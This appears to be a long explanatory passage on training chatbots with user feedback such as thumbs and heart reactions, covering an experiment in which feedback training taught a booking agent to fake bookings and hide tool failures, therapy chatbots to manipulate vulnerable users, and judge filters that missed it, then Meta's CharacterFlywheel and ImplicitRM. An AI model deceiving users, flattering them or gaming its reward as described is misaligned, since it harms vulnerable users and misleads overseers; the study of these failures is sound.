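The booking agent that had learned to deceive users scored the same on these tests as the original model, and the advice chatbot even looked less sycophantic than before. The tests contain no failed bookings or notes about gullible users, so nothing in them triggers the behaviour.

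A reader of the blog post proposed running the tests with each user's stored notes included. One of the researchers replied that this could be cheap enough to do regularly and would probably catch some, but not all, of the harm. Work on better tests has continued with *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), which cites the experiment and deals with measuring and detecting manipulation that targets people's vulnerabilities.

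Another possible check is to read the model's reasoning, but in this experiment that reasoning would have been easy to misjudge. When the researchers asked a therapy chatbot to explain its goals before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Some passages were more revealing. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiment, gives the example of a plan to make drug use sound like a necessary evil and leave out the consequences.

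### Safety data and judge models

The researchers tried two ways to keep training on thumbs ratings while preventing the harm. The first was to mix in publicly available safety data, in which people had chosen between safer and less safe answers. This helped little, even when the safety data made up as much as three quarters of the training examples. As the table shows, it did improve the therapy chatbot's scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have been more confident in a chatbot that was still harmful.

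One likely reason is that the safety data covered other prompts. On the therapy prompts, the simulated thumbs ratings were the only feedback. Meta's training on heart reactions had a similar gap.

The second approach used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a simple instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best, and none solved the problem in every setting.

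After filtering, the agent in the booking setting stopped inventing bookings and started talking users out of them. One user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. When the tool failed, the agent agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first, which sounds considerate on its own. The judge let many such replies through, even though it could see the error and its instructions gave hiding errors as an example of deception.

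In therapy and politics, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful. Williams and colleagues think it extrapolated from the conversations that remained. Suppose a user is thinking about going to a casino. "It's your decision" and "I'd advise against it" are both acceptable replies, but if the first always gets the thumbs-up, training makes the chatbot more approving. After enough rounds, it may encourage gambling, even though the training data contained no examples of that.

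The same could happen with the remedy that Han and colleagues proposed for Meta AI, because among responses helpful enough to pass, those in the style that attracts the most heart reactions would still get the highest reward.

### From simulated users to real ones

The experiment's biggest weakness is that the researchers wrote the users' tastes into the instructions for the model playing them. In the overspending conversations, for example, they told the model playing a vulnerable user that this user would like the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. The results show what a chatbot learns from such people, but not how common they are.

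Simulated users also behave differently from real ones. *MIMESIS* (2026), from researchers at Meta and two universities, argues that ordinary assistant models make overly cooperative users who state their wishes too plainly and are too much alike. Agents trained with the paper's more realistic simulator did better with nine unfamiliar simulated users than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. Users who are alike and explicit are probably easier to exploit, so Williams and colleagues' chatbots may have learned faster than they would have from real people.

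The researchers admit that some of the settings are unrealistic, since booking tools don't always fail and harmful choices don't reliably make people happier. They wanted to find out whether manipulation can arise in plausible situations, not how often it does. The booking setting serves that purpose best, because real tools sometimes fail and real users often can't tell when they do.

Another limitation is that Llama 3 8B is tiny by 2026 standards, and its safety training may have been easier to undo than a current model's. The researchers repeated the experiment with three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour rose in those too. A much larger model might take longer to learn the harmful behaviour, but it would also be better at identifying vulnerable users.

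Some evidence from real people comes from an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024), cited by Williams and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made language models better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers were right. This supports the part of the argument about deception, though the stakes were lower and the models had no personal information about the evaluators. In Anthropic's data on Claude, users gave a thumbs-up to potentially harmful conversations more often than to ordinary ones, which supports another part of the argument. Neither study tested whether training on feedback makes a model single out vulnerable users.

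Williams and colleagues also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. One of these platforms was an app from Chai Research, which had published a method for making its chatbots more engaging. This is concerning, but companion apps also attract lonely and distressed people, so such cases would be more likely there however the chatbots were trained.

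## Emoji signals and annotators' choices in Meta's AI characters

Meta also runs companion-style characters, for which it collected both users' reactions and annotators' choices. In July 2024 it launched AI Studio in the United States, which let anyone create an AI character and share it on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp or the web (Meta, 2024). Early examples included a stress ball that helps people through the working day and a dog that offers affirmations. In August 2026, Meta stopped letting people create or edit characters, but it kept the existing ones active and began moving them to newer models.

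Nie and colleagues developed the models behind Meta's AI characters in a repeated cycle called CharacterFlywheel. They tried to predict hearts, thumbs and other user behaviour, but judged the predictions too easy to exploit and relied on paid annotators for the main reward.

### Fifteen versions of one model

The team produced 15 versions between March 2024 and March 2025, seven for internal testing and then eight for the public. Once the product was open, the cycle ran roughly like this:

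1. Release a version and collect conversations from the public and from internal testers.
2. Remove private or unsafe material and near-duplicates, and keep the mixture varied. For example, no character may supply more than 3% of the conversations.
3. Have annotators compare responses, and train reward models.
4. Train a new version, starting from Llama 3.1 70B. It first imitates good responses, then gets small corrections from DPO, and finally goes through reinforcement learning.
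5. Compare the new version with the current one in an A/B test lasting a week.

The goal was engagement, which the team measured as breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of days in the test week on which a user took part. Depth is the average total activity, such as messages sent, among users who took part at least once. Depth alone could mislead. If five people send 20 messages each and another five send 2 each, depth is 11. If the second five stop, depth rises to 20 even though nobody is sending more messages, while breadth falls.

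Nie and colleagues calculated their margins of error from per-user totals, so someone who sends hundreds of messages counts as one observation. This avoids the main statistical problem in Meta's test of heart reactions.

### What the annotators judged

Annotators saw a character's description, the conversation so far and two possible responses, and chose the more engaging one. In static annotation, they read someone else's conversation. In interactive annotation, they chatted with the character themselves and made a choice after each turn.

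Besides choosing between responses, annotators marked needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor responses. In a separate task, they mildly provoked characters into breaking their instructions, and supplied a better response if both options failed. A thumbs-down could have marked the violations but not supplied the better response. The share of responses that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8.

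The team could also control which pairs went into the training data. It filtered out pairs whose responses differed too much in length or number of emoji, so that the reward model wouldn't simply learn to prefer longer text or more emoji. When the reward model turned out to favour English answers to people writing in Hindi, the team ordered extra pairs to correct it, which a developer can't do with users' heart reactions. Together with new training examples, the extra pairs cut failures on a difficult language test from 75% to 1.5%.

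This control is the main reason the team gave annotators' choices priority. User data stayed noisy even after extensive filtering.

The team trained two kinds of preference model on the choices. One used the Bradley-Terry formula to score each response separately, and its scores guided reinforcement learning. The other compared both responses directly to predict which was better. The team used it only to evaluate new versions, since a policy that has learned to exploit the first model's errors may not do as well when judged by the second.

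### Five signals from users

The team also tried to predict five things a user might do after a response. The last column gives other possible reasons for each behaviour.

| Signal | The team's interpretation | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writes again within 10 minutes | The response was engaging | The user is correcting a mistake |
| Heart | The response struck an emotional chord | The user is saying goodbye |
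| Thumbs-up | The response was helpful or accurate | The user has read it |
| Thumbs-down | The response was poor or wrong | The character rightly refused a request |
| Written feedback | The response needs improvement | The user wants a new feature |

For most of these, the team trained a classifier like P[Love], usually on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

In a small study, predictions of whether users would continue or give a thumbs-up correlated strongly with the scores of the annotator-trained preference model, and gave similar results when comparing versions. This agreement did not guarantee that the models were right, because the predicted scores trended upwards from version 7 to version 12, and version 12 did badly with real users.

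### Four biases in predicted reactions

Nie and colleagues concluded that these classifiers were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, and named four biases that a policy could exploit. They give no figures for the size of each bias. The examples below are invented.

Users often give a thumbs-up only after they get what they wanted. Suppose someone asks a cooking character for a dinner idea. The character asks whether they eat meat, the user says no, and the character suggests a lentil curry, which gets a thumbs-up. The question made the good suggestion possible, but it is labeled 0 and the suggestion is labeled 1. After training on many such chats, the classifier scores wordy answers higher than clarifying questions. A character trained on those scores might skip the question and suggest steak to a vegetarian. The models that Han and colleagues trained on hearts asked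 roughly half as many follow-up questions.

Users also tend to react as they leave. Someone spends an hour on an adventure with a pirate character and says good night. The character replies, "Sleep well, you're the finest sailor I know," and gets a thumbs-up. The user may be thanking it for the whole hour, but in the classifier's data the thumbs-up is attached to a compliment and a farewell. Nie and colleagues compare this with ChatGPT's sycophancy. The two problems overlap but differ, because OpenAI's model mostly flattered people who were still in a conversation and wanted an answer.

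The balance of positive and negative labels varied a lot between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose the training data contain 100 responses from romantic role-play, 60 of them labelled positive, and 100 from image requests, 20 of them positive. A classifier that detects only romance, not quality, will rank a random positive example above a random negative one 71% of the time, counting ties as half, so it will look moderately accurate. Its scores do no harm as a reward if every response to a prompt gets the same bonus, but a policy can get a larger bonus by making its responses look more romantic. For example, an image sent with "Here's your sunset, darling" may score higher than the same image sent with "Here's your sunset".

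The mood of earlier turns also affected the scores. For example, a user might laugh at a comedian character's jokes for ten minutes and then ask when a show starts. If the character gives the wrong time, the classifier still predicts a thumbs-up, because it reads the whole conversation and the user has been happy. It would also predict a thumbs-up for the right time, so the two responses' scores differ too little to be of much use in training.

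Standard GRPO can make this worse, because it divides each score's difference from the group average by the spread of the scores. Four responses with scores of 0.81, 0.82, 0.82 and 0.83 get rewards of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 would give the same rewards. If the classifier has mostly judged the user's mood, the tiny differences between responses may be accidental, and GRPO scales them up to the same size as large ones.

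The preference model trained on annotators' choices was also affected by context, with systematically lower scores in longer conversations. When the team looked for difficult prompts by picking those with the lowest average scores, it got four times too many from role-play and romance, so it switched to prompts whose responses varied most in score. The effect of context would largely cancel out, though, when training compared responses to the same prompt.

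Earlier turns can also influence the policy directly, because language models imitate the style of the conversation they are continuing. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emoji from the text that the reward model scored, so emoji couldn't directly affect the score. The average number of emoji per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the increase to emoji already in the conversations. That is plausible, but the reward model could still favor cheerful wording, and a character that learns to write more cheerfully may also add emoji. Repeating the run with emoji-free conversations would help separate the two explanations.

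### Predicted thumbs as a filter

The team kept two of the five signals, predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation, and used them only in rejection sampling, which selects examples for the new version to imitate. For each prompt from recent conversations, a suitable model from a pool wrote several responses. The reward model scored them, and the best one entered the training set if its score was high enough. The two user signals served as additional scores in the ranking.

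Nie and colleagues kept these two signals because they had performed most consistently. They don't explain what was wrong with the heart. One possible advantage of the pair is that their errors partly offset each other. A farewell tends to get a thumbs-up but no answer, while a clarifying question tends to get an answer but no thumbs-up. If both signals counted about equally, neither kind of response would have an obvious advantage.

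A filter also limits how much a bad score can change the model. If a character says a premature goodbye in 1% of its responses, picking the best of ten can raise that share to 10% at most, before the minimum score removes any prompts. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each round can make the goodbye a little more likely and the next round samples from the changed model. Han and colleagues picked the best of only four responses at a time, but they repeated this over about 10,000 training steps.

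The protection weakens if the developer repeats the filter with every version. The CharacterFlywheel team rebuilt its selection each time, so a small preference for flattery could still accumulate over 15 versions, though more slowly and with an A/B test in between.

The team reports A/B tests of image generation, training prompts and the training algorithm, but none that compares selection with and without the user signals. It is therefore unclear whether, or how much, the predicted thumbs contributed.

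In an earlier filtering experiment at the chatbot company Chai Research, described in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on labels derived automatically from users' behaviour. They used it during chats to reject low-scoring responses before users saw them. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. The chatbot, GPT-J 6B, was small and rather weak, so there was a lot of room for improvement. But the size of the effect also suggests that if the signal favours the wrong thing, users will notice the difference even without reinforcement learning.

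### The failure of version 12

Before releasing a version, the team calculated its win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model ranked the new version's response above the old one's. It did this separately for conversations from the public product and from internal testing.

| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
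| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic and the lowest on internal traffic. Breadth didn't change, and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had trained the model to write responses that the reward model scored too highly.

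Both win rates come from preference models trained on annotators' pairwise choices. "User" and "internal" refer to where the conversations came from, so "user traffic" does not mean user reactions. These numbers show overfitting to annotators' choices, so version 12 does not prove that training on emoji fails.

User signals might still have contributed to version 12's failure. Nie and colleagues describe the reward in general as a preference score plus auxiliary scores from user signals, and they mention version 12 among their reasons for keeping those signals out of reinforcement learning. But they don't say whether version 12's reward included any. Without that detail, the failure is evidence against optimizing any learned reward too hard, but only very weak evidence against training on reactions.

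The team also criticises version 12 for using too many emoji, meaning emoji the characters wrote rather than reactions from users. But the detailed results don't show an obvious jump. 16.7% of version 12's responses contained an emoji, compared with 15.9% for version 11 and 20.2% for version 10.

The fall in depth was only just statistically significant, with a margin of error of 2.7 percentage points. One false positive among the table's 16 engagement results would be unsurprising. Version 12's lack of any gain is stronger evidence of a problem, because its predicted improvement was the largest of any version.

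Afterwards the team set a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%. The table gives this rule little support, since versions 11 and 14 both exceeded 65% on user traffic and had the two largest gains in breadth. A large gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign, because no other public version did so well on one kind of conversation and so badly on the other. But this pattern is also based on a single failure.

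Six of the eight versions increased both the breadth and depth of engagement. Nie and colleagues count seven, but version 8 lost a little breadth and version 12 lost depth. Some of the gains had little to do with feedback. All of version 9's 1.7% improvement in breadth came from letting users ask for images.

### Testing the annotators' preference model

The final preference model agreed with annotators on 74.6% of static comparisons and 65.0% of interactive ones. Guessing would give 50%. But its training data included choices from every batch in this test. Three earlier models did much worse on the first batch collected after their own training data.

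| Trained on choices up to | Static, latest batch | Static, next batch | Interactive, latest batch | Interactive, next batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 60.8% | 50.3% |
| 18 October 2024 | 72.1% | 55.7% | 64.4% | 51.0% |
| 18 November 2024 | 72.5% | 61.9% | 62.8% | 54.6% |

On new interactive chats, two of the three models did barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning keeps producing responses that the reward model hasn't seen, so accuracy on the next batch is a better guide to how well the reward works during training than accuracy on the latest batch. However, the next batch also contains new conversations.

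*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why collecting more of the old data may not solve this. When a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, its best approximation depends on which responses it is fitted to. As the policy changes, the best fit to its old responses stops being the best fit to its new ones. Training might then produce the wrong policy even with unlimited data from the old one.

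The CharacterFlywheel team trained the same model on prompts from users' conversations with the latest version and, separately, on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the recent prompts led to 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Users' conversations were therefore valuable for training, regardless of how useful their reactions were.

Some of the low accuracy comes from disagreement among annotators. If one label in five contradicts what most annotators would choose, a model that always agrees with the majority scores 80%. One that agrees with the majority on 70% of pairs scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%.

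To measure this effect, the team had three annotators judge each pair in a sample of user conversations. After further training, a reward model's accuracy rose only from 59.0% to 60.2% when measured against the choice of one randomly picked annotator, but from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where all three agreed. Single judgments were too noisy to show the improvement clearly.

However, a model trained on one randomly picked judgment per pair did as well on the unanimous pairs as a model trained only on unanimous pairs. This is consistent with random errors averaging out, and it suggests that the lack of a second reader does not explain why reactions in private chats are so hard to use. The four biases are more serious because they push many labels in the same direction.

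Nie and colleagues publish accuracy figures showing how weak the earlier annotator-trained models were on new data, but no comparable figures for the user signal classifiers, so readers cannot tell whether predicted thumbs were weaker. The team also did not run a controlled comparison of the two kinds of feedback, as researchers had done with translations.

### Two verdicts from the same company

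Han and colleagues called hearts a "solid proxy" for user satisfaction and used them as a reward with limited weight, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Eight months later, Nie and colleagues rejected training directly on predicted reactions, but left open whether it could be made to work.

Both teams noticed that reactions cluster at the end of conversations and that predicted reactions discourage questions, but their conclusions differ, partly because they measured success differently. In their A/B tests, Han and colleagues counted hearts per message, which a chatbot can raise by saying goodbye early. The CharacterFlywheel team counted days of use and total activity, which an early goodbye is likely to lower.

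Many people use Meta AI to get a task done, while the characters exist mainly for conversation and entertainment. A character fails if it loses the user's attention, so the team had more reason to worry about conversations ending early.

Both teams sought engagement, so it would be wrong to treat users as representing popularity and annotators as representing quality. Han and colleagues chose the heart partly because people who gave hearts were more likely to return, and Nie and colleagues asked annotators which response was more engaging. Annotators who answer that question carefully will favour a gripping response over a dull one, even if the dull one would do the user more good.

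Two studies of companion chatbots give reasons to distinguish engagement from benefit. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the conversations of people who had developed delusions while using chatbots. After a message that expressed romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also lasted longer after a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations in an unusual group, and people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to express romantic interest. But a reward for keeping conversations going would still count such messages as successes.

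*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined chatbots that try to stop users from leaving. It points out that anger can also increase activity for a while, because a user may stay to complain or correct the chatbot. A developer who sees only that the user wrote again within ten minutes would give an angry complaint and a delighted reply the same positive label. The CharacterFlywheel team trained its predicted-continuation score on labels of this kind.

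## Learning when most users do not react

On Meta AI, 999 in 1,000 messages get no heart, so a developer who trains on hearts has to decide how to interpret a missing one. Han and colleagues labelled these messages 0, but statisticians have developed more careful ways to handle the same problem with film ratings, search clicks and medical records. In March 2026, Wang and colleagues adapted these methods to chatbots as ImplicitRM.

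### How many messages a test needs

Suppose a developer wants to find out whether a new version raises the heart rate from 0.10% to 0.11%, a relative increase of 10%. A standard formula gives the number of messages that each version has to send:

messages per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d² ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the current rate and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With p = 0.001 and d = 0.0001:

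16 × 0.001 × 0.999 / 0.0001² ≈ 1.6 million

The old version would then collect about 1,600 hearts and the new one about 1,760. The standard error of the difference is √(1,600 + 1,760), or about 58 hearts. The expected gap of 160 hearts is therefore about 2.8 standard errors, which matches the sum of 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula.

When reactions are rare, precision depends almost entirely on how many are collected. Detecting a 10% change takes about 1,600 reactions per version. BlenderBot 3 received a thumbs-up on 2% of its responses, so it would have needed about 80,000 messages to collect that many. Meta over-represented hearts in the training data, but doing so does not produce more reactions.

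Zhang, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents*, report a trial at Google Labs that ran into this limit. Their agent turns a written request into screens for an app or website. The new version first planned three possible designs and picked one by weighted random choice, so that repeated requests wouldn't all look the same. The trial lasted 54 days and covered 3.39 million tasks, and each version produced about 2.18 million screens.

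Users gave the old version 430 thumbs-downs and the new one 366, or 0.197 and 0.168 per 1,000 screens. The new version's rate was 14.6% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 32.8% lower to 3.5% higher. The rate was lower in six of eight weekly groups, which is weak support because chance alone would produce a lower rate in at least six groups about one time in seven.

If every thumbs-down were independent, the interval would run from a fall of about 26% to a fall of about 2%, and the result would be significant. Zhang and colleagues instead calculated their interval from groups of users, which allows for people who give several thumbs-downs. At this rate, the formula gives a requirement of 8 million screens per version to detect a 10% change, but the wider interval suggests that roughly twice as many are needed.

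Common events are much easier to measure. In the same trial, a language model judged that users asked for corrections in about 38% of conversations with either version. With 87,416 conversations, the margin of error for the relative difference was only 2.4%.

### When the worse answer gets more hearts

A large enough company can wait for more hearts, but waiting doesn't remove bias. The bias comes from the second factor in this product:

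observed reaction rate = share of users who like the response × reaction propensity

In a made-up example, a chatbot can answer the same questions in a warm or a plain style.

| | Warm answers | Plain answers |
|---|---|---|
| Users who like them | 60% | 70% |
| Reaction propensity | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Observed reaction rate | 0.18% | 0.07% |
| Observed rate divided by propensity | 60% | 70% |

More people like the plain answers, but the warm ones get over twice as many hearts. Comparing answers to the same prompt doesn't correct this, because users' propensity to react depends on the style of the answer. Dividing each observed rate by its propensity restores the right order.

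In the same example, a missing heart is only weak evidence that the user disliked the answer. Out of a million warm answers, users like 600,000 and react to 1,800. Of the 998,200 answers without a heart, users like 598,200, or 59.9%, compared with 60% of all warm answers. A developer who labels every answer without a heart 0 is therefore wrong about most of them.

### Positive and unlabelled examples

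Researchers call this kind of data positive and unlabelled, because some examples are known to be positive and the rest could be positive or negative. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed. A patient without a diagnosis may be healthy or may never have seen a doctor.

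What a developer can learn from such data depends on how the positive examples got their labels. Bekker and colleagues distinguish three cases, which translate to hearts as follows:

| Assumption | What it would mean for hearts |
|---|---|
| Selected completely at random | Every liked answer has the same chance of a heart |
| Selected at random | The chance depends on recorded features, such as topic or tone |
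| Selected not at random | The chance also depends on how likely people are to like the answer |

If every liked answer has the same chance of getting a heart, counting silence as dislike makes predicted scores too low but keeps them in the right order, which is enough to pick the best of several responses. With a propensity of 10%, an answer that 90% of users like gets a predicted score of 9%, and one that 30% like gets 3%.

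Heart reactions don't fit this assumption, because people react much more in some kinds of conversation than in others. They may not fit the weaker assumption either. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) states that modelling becomes impossible when labelling depends on variables missing from the data. For a chatbot, these variables could include the user's habits and mood.

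### Weighting by propensity

A developer who knows the propensities can use a well-established correction called inverse propensity weighting. Each observed case counts 1/propensity times, so a case with a 5% chance of being observed counts as 20 cases.

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) used film ratings to show that missing feedback can distort an evaluation and that weighting can correct it. The researchers took a dataset in which they knew every rating and revealed about 5% of them, with low ratings less likely to appear. They then compared two artificial prediction systems. The first mistook some one-star films for five-star films, and the second made the same mistake with four-star films. The first system's true average error was 0.102 stars, and the second's was 0.026. Judged only on the revealed ratings, their errors were 0.011 and 0.173,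 so the worse system looked far better. Weighting the revealed ratings gave estimates of 0.102 and 0.026, which matched the true errors.

Schnabel and colleagues had set the propensities themselves, and their revealed ratings included bad ones. A developer with thumbs in both directions also sees some dislikes, but one with only hearts never does. Bekker and colleagues therefore changed the weights. A heart with propensity e stands for 1/e liked answers, of which all but one are hidden among the silent ones:

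- Count each answer with a heart as liked, with weight 1/e.
- Count the same answer as disliked, with the negative weight 1 − 1/e.
- Count each silent answer as disliked, with weight 1.

For the million warm answers, dividing the 1,800 hearts by 0.003 gives 600,000 liked answers. The negative weights subtract 598,200 from the 998,200 silent answers, leaving 400,000 disliked ones. Both totals are correct, although the developer hasn't identified which answers were disliked.

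Dividing by the propensity increases random error. In a sample of only 10,000 plain answers, about 7 would get a heart, give or take 2.6, so the estimated share of users who like them would be 70%, give or take 26 percentage points. One accidental heart would count as 1,000 liked answers.

Small errors in the propensity also matter. If the developer sets the propensity for plain answers at 0.15% instead of 0.1%, the estimated share of users who like them falls to 47%, and the warm answers rank higher again. At 0.05%, the estimate is 140%. *PUe* (2026) warns that the bias can become especially large when an incorrect propensity is close to zero, as it is for heart reactions.

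### Doubly robust estimation

A doubly robust estimate adds a second safeguard, a model that predicts the verdict for every answer. The observed verdicts then correct its predictions:

estimate = average prediction + average of [(verdict − prediction) / propensity for rated answers, 0 for others]

Suppose each of 1,000 answers has a 10% chance of being rated (its propensity), and users rate 100 of them and like 70. If the model predicts that users like 80% of all answers, the correction is (70 − 80)/0.1/1,000 = −0.1, which lowers the estimate from 80% to 70%. If the model correctly predicts 70%, the correction is zero, and the estimate is right even if the developer has the wrong propensity. The estimate is therefore correct if either the predictions or the propensities are correct.

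This method also requires data on dislikes. A developer who applies it to hearts and counts silence as a dislike repeats the original mistake.

### How ImplicitRM works

Wang and colleagues designed ImplicitRM for data that contains no recorded dislikes and where the probability that a user reacts is unknown. It divides answers into four groups by whether the user liked the answer and whether the user was inclined to react. Users leave a visible reaction only when both are true.

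Suppose the current estimates for an answer are a 60% chance that the user likes it and a 50% propensity. Then the chance of a reaction is 30%, and the remaining 70% divides like this:

| Group without a reaction | Overall chance | Share of silent cases |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it, not inclined to react | 30% | 43% |
| Disliked it, inclined to react | 20% | 29% |
| Disliked it, not inclined to react | 20% | 29% |

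If no reaction arrives, the method treats the answer as 43% liked and 57% disliked instead of labelling it 0. Training repeats these steps:

1. A frozen language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers.
2. One small network uses these numbers to estimate the chance that the user liked the response, and another estimates the propensity.
3. The method calculates the group shares for every silent response, as in the table.
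4. Both networks train on these shares as if they were labels, which changes their estimates for the next round.

Statisticians call this expectation-maximisation. Bekker and colleagues had used the same formula for unlabelled examples in 2018. After training, the first network serves as the reward model.

Wang and colleagues prove that the training objective is unbiased if the estimated group shares equal the true ones. But the group shares are calculated from the estimates of liking and propensity, so the proof assumes that the method has already done the difficult task of estimating both accurately. They also assume that a reaction always means approval, and leave accidental taps to future work. *CausalRM*, a companion paper, deals with noisy feedback.

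### Results with simulated reactions

The experiments used three public datasets with known ratings. Two covered the helpfulness or overall quality of answers, and the third covered their harmfulness. The researchers split each dataset's ratings at the median into liked and disliked, then hid some of the likes.

The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that a reward model's predictions explain. A model with an R² of 0 does no better than always predicting the average label.

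| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counted as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust estimation | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Best rival on each dataset | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on every dataset, though another method had a lower average absolute error on the first two. The poor results for weighting and doubly robust estimation are weak evidence against those methods, because the researchers had adapted them by counting silence as dislike. ImplicitRM also worked with other frozen models, reaching 0.75 on PKU-SafeRLHF with Qwen3-8B.

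However, the simulation left out the uneven propensities that ImplicitRM is supposed to correct. The researchers chose at random which likes to hide, so every liked answer in a dataset had the same chance of a visible reaction, unlike the warm and plain answers above. Several competing methods assume a uniform propensity, which was true here, so ImplicitRM's lead over them can't come from correcting uneven propensities.

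Wang and colleagues also tested a version with the propensity network frozen. It did worse, and they concluded that propensities vary between answers. But the frozen network may have been fixed at the wrong value, which would lower performance even if the true propensity were uniform.

In tests of ImplicitRM, the share of likes that produced a reaction ranged from 10% to 90%. On UltraFeedback, its lead in R² over counting silence as dislike shrank from about 0.65 to 0.10 as reactions became more common. Part of the large lead at 10% comes from using R², which penalises scores that are too low even when they are in the right order. Even the lowest share tested, 10%, is more than 30 times the share for the warm answers in the example.

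Policy training is a more informative test, because GRPO uses only the differences between scores for the same prompt. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with reward models learned from the safety dataset. On the safety test HarmBench, 84% of its responses were safe when the reward model had counted a missing reaction as a dislike, 91% with the best competing method and 93% with ImplicitRM. So ImplicitRM seems to have improved the ranking too. But training lasted only 20 steps, and the simulated users liked safe answers. Real users of Meta AI rarely gave a heart to a refusal, so hearts would have contained less information about safety than these simulated likes did.

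### Two explanations for the same hearts

With real reactions, a developer sees only the product of liking and propensity. Many pairs of numbers have the same product.

| | Warm: liked | Warm: propensity | Plain: liked | Plain: propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 60% | 0.3% | 70% | 0.1% |
| Explanation B | 90% | 0.2% | 35% | 0.2% |

Explanations A and B both predict reaction rates of 0.18% and 0.07%. The developer should train the chatbot to write plainly if A is true and warmly if B is true. Collecting a billion more messages would not show which is true, because they would fit both explanations equally well.

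ImplicitRM's updates leave it at whichever of A or B it starts from. If it starts from B, it counts the 1,800 warm answers with a reaction as liked, along with 898,200 of the silent ones. That is 900,000 in a million, so its estimate stays at 90%. If it starts from A, it counts only 598,200 silent answers as liked, and its estimate stays at 60%. The result therefore depends on the networks' starting values and on which patterns they learn most easily.

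The formulas also treat liking and propensity identically. If both networks start with identical estimates, both end at the square root of the observed rate, which is 4.2% for warm answers and 2.6% for plain ones, so warm answers still rank above plain ones. In a simulation with a uniform propensity, though, taking the square root would keep the right order and raise R². For example, if everyone likes half of the answers, nobody likes the rest and the propensity is 10%, R² rises from −0.62 to 0.06. A method can therefore beat the simplest approach in such a test without separating liking from propensity.

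Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2023) state in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* that liking and propensity cannot be separated in general. If both follow a logistic formula, the data determine the two formulas but not which one describes liking. Rejchel and colleagues choose between them by assuming that liking depends more strongly on the recorded features. The reverse may be true for hearts. In explanation A, a warm tone triples the propensity but changes liking by only 10 percentage points.

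Another way to separate propensity from liking is to let propensity depend on fewer features. This would work if people reacted more on phones than on computers but liked the same answers on both. It fails when an answer's wording affects both propensity and liking, as warmth does. ImplicitRM trains its two networks on the same inputs and reactions, and *Unconfounded Propensity Estimation for Unbiased Ranking* (2023) calls separation infeasible in that situation.

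Search engines have a similar problem, since people click on the top result partly because it is at the top. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) shows that a developer can separate the effects of relevance and position if the same or similar results appear in different positions, for example after random swaps. A chatbot developer could likewise show the same answer with a large or small heart button to measure the button's effect. But changing an answer's tone changes the answer itself, so swaps can't measure how tone affects users' propensity to react.

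### Asking users at random

The missing information has to come from a source other than voluntary reactions, such as a prompt shown after randomly chosen messages that asks whether the user liked the answer. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes methods that use ratings of randomly selected items to correct a propensity model trained on voluntary ratings. Ratings of random items are hard to collect in large numbers, but a developer doesn't need many.

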